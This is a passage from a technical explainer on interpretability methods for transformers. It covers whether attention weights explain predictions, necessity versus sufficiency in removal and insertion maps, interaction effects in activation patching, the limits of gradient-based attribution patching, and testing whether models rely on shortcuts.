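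Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- They trained models with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) hardly changed, for example from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it.
- They trained the same model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. For one class in a diabetes dataset it varied a lot, which makes the altered weights there less remarkable.
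- They gave the attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation, and measured how well it then classified the texts.
- They trained complete "adversary" models to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible.

The last test partly supports Jain and Wallace. On the diabetes data, one adversary had the same F1 score as the original, 0.775, although its attention differed by 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69. But the adversaries' weights were usually poor guides for the simpler model:

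| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

So the original weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, but the table shows their value to a different model. It doesn't show that the LSTM would have changed its answer if a highly weighted word had been missing. Wiegreffe and Pinter think earlier work has largely left unanswered whether high weights lead a model to its prediction.

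Much of this also applies to images. For each token, a head in ViT-B/16 uses 197 attention weights, which must sum to 1, to produce 64 numbers. The weights could therefore change slightly in at least 197 − 1 − 64 = 132 independent directions without changing the head's output, so every photograph has alternative attention maps that give identical predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies, because the model's queries and keys would not produce those alternative weights.

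The case for attention maps is in one respect weaker for a ViT than for the text models, which had one attention layer directly before the classifier. A ViT has many attention layers, with skip connections around them, and its tokens already mix information from several patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, therefore treats raw attention as only a partial view of the information flow. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) found that attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM on medical images but worse than methods designed for transformers. Similarly, in an earlier experiment on text, recounted in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words and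 watched how soon the decision flipped. Attention combined with its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone.

Attention can also be nearly the same when the outcome is different. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a particular word. The average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages therefore don't explain why the model complied in some cases and not in others.

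### Two cues and two opposite answers

Even a heatmap made by intervention can mislead if it shows only necessity or only sufficiency. Suppose a class score depends on two cues, each worth 1 when present and 0 when absent. In one model, the score is the larger of the two values, as when either a zebra's head or its flank is enough for the model to recognise it. In a second model, the score is their product, as when the model recognises a Granny Smith apple only if something is both green and round. In a third, the score is their average.

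| Score | Both cues | One cue | No cue | Fall when one is removed | Rise when one is inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the score is the larger of the two cue values, removing either cue changes nothing, while inserting either one into a blank image restores the full score. A removal map would be blank even though the score depends entirely on these cues. If the score is their product, removing either cue reduces the score to zero and inserting either one alone has no effect, so the insertion map would be blank.

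Combining the two tests into one map would not distinguish the three mechanisms, because the average of the fall and the rise is 0.5 for every cue in all three models. A heatmap has one number for each patch, but describing even two cues requires the scores with both present, with each one alone and with neither. Deletion and insertion curves provide some of this information by changing growing groups of patches, but only in the order that the heatmap gives.

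The cues could equally be attention heads or the tokens of a layer. Removing heads one at a time will miss any head whose role another can fill, while heads that have an effect only in combination will be missed if they are inserted one at a time.

### Interactions inside activation patching

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem affects activation patching in general. Researchers usually read a patching result as the effect that passes through one component (an "indirect effect" in statistics), but the result also depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

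Four runs are enough to see why. Let $Y_{cr}$ be the model's output, where $c$ is 1 if the component has its value from the original image and 0 if it has its value from the comparison image. The index $r$ does the same for everything that bypasses the component, such as the skip connection and the other heads in the layer. Later layers respond to the mixture as usual. Removing the component's contribution from the original run changes the output by

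$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{01}$$

and inserting it into the comparison run changes the output by

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}$$

NIE stands for natural indirect effect and PIE for pure indirect effect. (The labels vary between authors, and some use "natural" for the second quantity.) Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

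For the larger of two cues, the NIE is 0, the PIE is 1 and the interaction is −1. For their product, the NIE is 1, the PIE is 0 and the interaction is +1. A negative interaction means that the component matters less when the rest of the model runs on the original image, and a positive one means it matters more.

The size of the interaction depends on how far the two images are apart and on how non-linear the later layers are. Let $g(s,t)$ be the output when the component has moved a fraction $s$ of the way from its comparison value to its original value, and the bypass a fraction $t$. The interaction adds up how much the effect of moving one depends on the position of the other:

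$$\mathrm{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,dt\,ds, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le K\,\lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert$$

Here $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the full changes in the component and the bypass, and $K$ is the maximum curvature of the later computation between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the two contributions add up, but we have no reason to expect this in a ViT because its later layers are non-linear.

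All the experiments used language models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE. When the two texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. With larger differences between the texts, the correlation fell to about 0.51 on two tasks, and to as low as 0.10 in bigger versions of GPT-2.

One of those tasks is to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Earlier research had identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as the circuit for this task and had worked out what most of them do. The head with the largest PIE, 2.575, had an interaction of −2.281, so its NIE was only 0.294, the 12th highest. In contrast, nine heads that detect repeated names and pass the result on all ranked in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them did by PIE,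 because their output is useful only when other heads can use it. Either ranking alone would have left out known parts of the circuit.

Groups of components also interact. Removing the 26 circuit heads lowered the lead of the correct name by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was removed. A circuit's score therefore depends on the state of the components around it, which is another reason not to read it as the circuit's own contribution.

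However, a negative interaction does not prove that one component backs up another. Earlier research had described four heads as backups for the main name-copying heads, and all four had negative interactions. But removing the main heads barely changed the effect of three of them. Finding out which components substitute for each other still requires removing them together.

Methods based on activation patching can therefore measure different things in ViTs. Wang and Lu's withdrawability and the circuit search by Żukowska and colleagues remove information from the original run, whereas CAAP inserts it into a nearly blank one. Huang and Chang copied tokens in both directions, which is the better design. The two unaltered runs are needed anyway, so calculating the interaction takes only one additional run per component.

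### Choosing the comparison image

In the name task, which heads the test could find depended on the comparison text. When the researchers only swapped the two names, both texts still contained a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition behaved much the same in both. One such head ranked second when the comparison text had no repeated name, but fell out of the top 26 when the names were swapped.

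The same would happen with photographs. Comparing a zebra with a brown horse in the same pose tests what the model does with stripes. Comparing it with empty grassland tests the whole animal, and comparing it with a white image tests the animal and the scene together. A head that detects legs could have no effect in the first comparison and a large effect in the second. Both results would be correct, but neither would show that the head doesn't matter for zebras.

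Very similar images keep interactions small and make it clear which property changed, but they hide every component that responds to both in the same way. Very different images reveal more components, but they allow larger interactions and are more likely to put the model into an unusual state. A claim that holds for several comparison images is better supported than one based on a large effect with a single image. A heatmap of these effects needs the comparison image printed next to it.

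### When gradients replace the intervention

Researchers often estimate the results of activation patching from a gradient. This shortcut, attribution patching, requires only two forward runs and one backward pass. If a component has the value $a$ in the original run and $a'$ in the comparison run, the estimated effect of inserting $a$ on an output $m$ is

$$(a - a') \cdot \nabla_{a'}\, m$$

The gradient-based estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate it has at $a'$. Suppose later layers respond only when a component's value exceeds 2, so that the output is $m = \max(0, a - 2)$. Raising the value from $a' = 1$ to $a = 5$ increases the output by 3, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 1 is zero.

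In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) checked the shortcut in two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They kept the images the same and changed the instruction, for example by using a synonym, reversing a direction or deleting the text. They then copied the output of an attention step from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one, and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed. The correlation between the shortcut's estimates and the measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

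The reported significance levels imply about 60 pairs of estimates and effects for π0.5. With so few pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.33, but even 0.33 would be too low for the estimates to approximate the effects usefully.

The gradient sometimes got the sign of an effect wrong. When the instruction said "left" instead of "right", it predicted effects close to zero or slightly positive at four layers of π0.5, while the real effects were clearly negative. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect at these layers. Leaving out the instructions with reversed directions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, but the ordinary correlation only to 0.097, so these cases don't account for the whole failure. Wulff and Cangelosi also point to the many non-linear steps between early layers and the output, but depth alone can't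 be the reason, because the shortcut worked well in GR00T N1.7, whose action module has 32 layers.

Neither model is an image classifier, and the change was to an instruction rather than a photograph. But the shortcut relies on the same assumption in a ViT, where Żukowska and colleagues found that a gradient estimate was little better than chance at selecting connections. The quality of the estimate differs so much between models that researchers have to compare it with real activation patching on a sample of layers in the model they are studying, even if the two matched well in another model.

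### Position and content

Even when an intervention shows that a token in a late layer matters, the part of the image at that token's position may not matter, because information has moved between tokens by then. In Wang and Lu's experiments, the same kind of correction to background tokens worked much better while those tokens still controlled the prediction than it did afterwards. For ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, accuracy on the hardest group of images was 8.6 percentage points higher with the best early correction than with the best late one.

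Testing a claim about the photograph therefore requires changing the photograph. One can alter the pixels at the heatmap's bright position and check whether the prediction changes, then restore the late token from the original run and check whether the original prediction returns. If altering pixels elsewhere changes the late token's effect, its content came at least partly from there. Patch decoding can produce inverted maps, so the brightest late tokens may not be on the object.

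Activation patching also can't show which part of a token's content mattered. In Huang and Chang's counting model, a token that changes the answer might hold the count or only an intermediate signal. One could test this by varying the source image. If the token holds the count, copying it from any image with three objects should have the same effect, whether the objects are squares or rectangles and wherever they are. If the effect disappears when only the shapes change, that would suggest the token holds something more specific than a count.

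For a zebra, the equivalent test would be to copy tokens from an image of a striped sofa. If the sofa tokens raise the zebra logit as much as tokens from a real zebra do, the effect probably comes from the stripes. Without such a comparison, a label like "the zebra pathway" is an interpretation of where the effect occurs.

### Representing a shortcut and relying on it

The difference between containing information and using it matters most for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training images but are unrelated to the task. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) searched a model trained on biased images for the visual patterns that made up its shortcut. These patterns predicted the labels on images with the same bias, but not on images without it.

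They then looked for the same patterns, defined by the same example images, in a model trained without the bias. That model still represented them as separate patterns in coherent parts of the image. When the researchers tested it on biased images, the patterns again predicted the labels. How well a pattern predicts the labels therefore depends on the test images as well as the model, and a map of where a shortcut is represented could look much the same whether or not the model had learned to exploit it.

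The evidence that the model relied on the patterns came from an intervention, in which weakening the patterns changed how much the predictions depended on them. The patterns were traceable through most layers and faded only in the final stage, where the model pools spatial detail before classifying. The finding about fading may not apply to a ViT that classifies from a class token, because it has no pooling step.

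*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests reliance more directly, with images that contain only the shortcut. Models classify small pictures of clothing with a coloured patch, a photographic background or a colour tint added as the shortcut. One set of test images keeps the garment on a plain background of average colour. Another keeps only the shortcut, which always matches the correct class, so a model that relied on it completely could reach 100% accuracy.

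High accuracy on the second set shows that the shortcut alone is enough for the model to identify the class, but low accuracy doesn't show that the model ignores the shortcut, which might work only in combination with a garment. Ruling that out requires a third set, in which the garment stays and the shortcut is the one for the wrong class. In the background images, the garment's area is filled in with the average colour to hide the class. This works only if the filled area doesn't follow the garment's outline, because a shoe-shaped patch would still reveal the class.

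### Matching the claim to the heatmap

Each kind of heatmap below supports a limited claim by itself. Every test in the last column needs a stated comparison image or replacement value. A result from one photograph applies only to that photograph until tests on other photographs confirm it.

| Heatmap | Strongest claim it supports alone | Test needed for a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in one layer | The class token gave these tokens more weight in this layer | Block those links and measure the class logit |
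| Attention rollout | Under the method's assumptions, these patches have the largest share of the combined attention weights | Remove the patches, alone and together, and replace the tokens along the supposed path |
| Gradient, or attention times gradient | A very small change here would raise or lower the class score | Make a full-sized change and compare its size and sign with the estimate |
| Relevance | The method's rules assign this share of the logit to the patch | Remove and insert the patch, and compare the effects with the shares |
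| Linear probe | This information can be read from the token | Change the information in the token and measure the predicted class |
| Patch decoding | The model's own classifier would give this token a high score for the class | Replace the token before the last attention step and measure the class logit |
| Removal of single patches or components | With everything else in place, the score depends on this part by this amount | Remove parts in combination to find substitutes, and insert each one alone |
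| Insertion into a blank image, as in CAAP | This region can support the class with almost nothing else present | Remove the region from the full photograph |
| Activation patching over layers and tokens | For this pair of images, replacing these tokens at this layer changes the output by this amount | Copy in the other direction, change the comparison image, and use sources that share only one property |
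| Circuit of heads, MLPs or features | These parts together preserve the output on the tested images | Predict the effect of a new intervention on the full model, and run the same search on a model with random weights |
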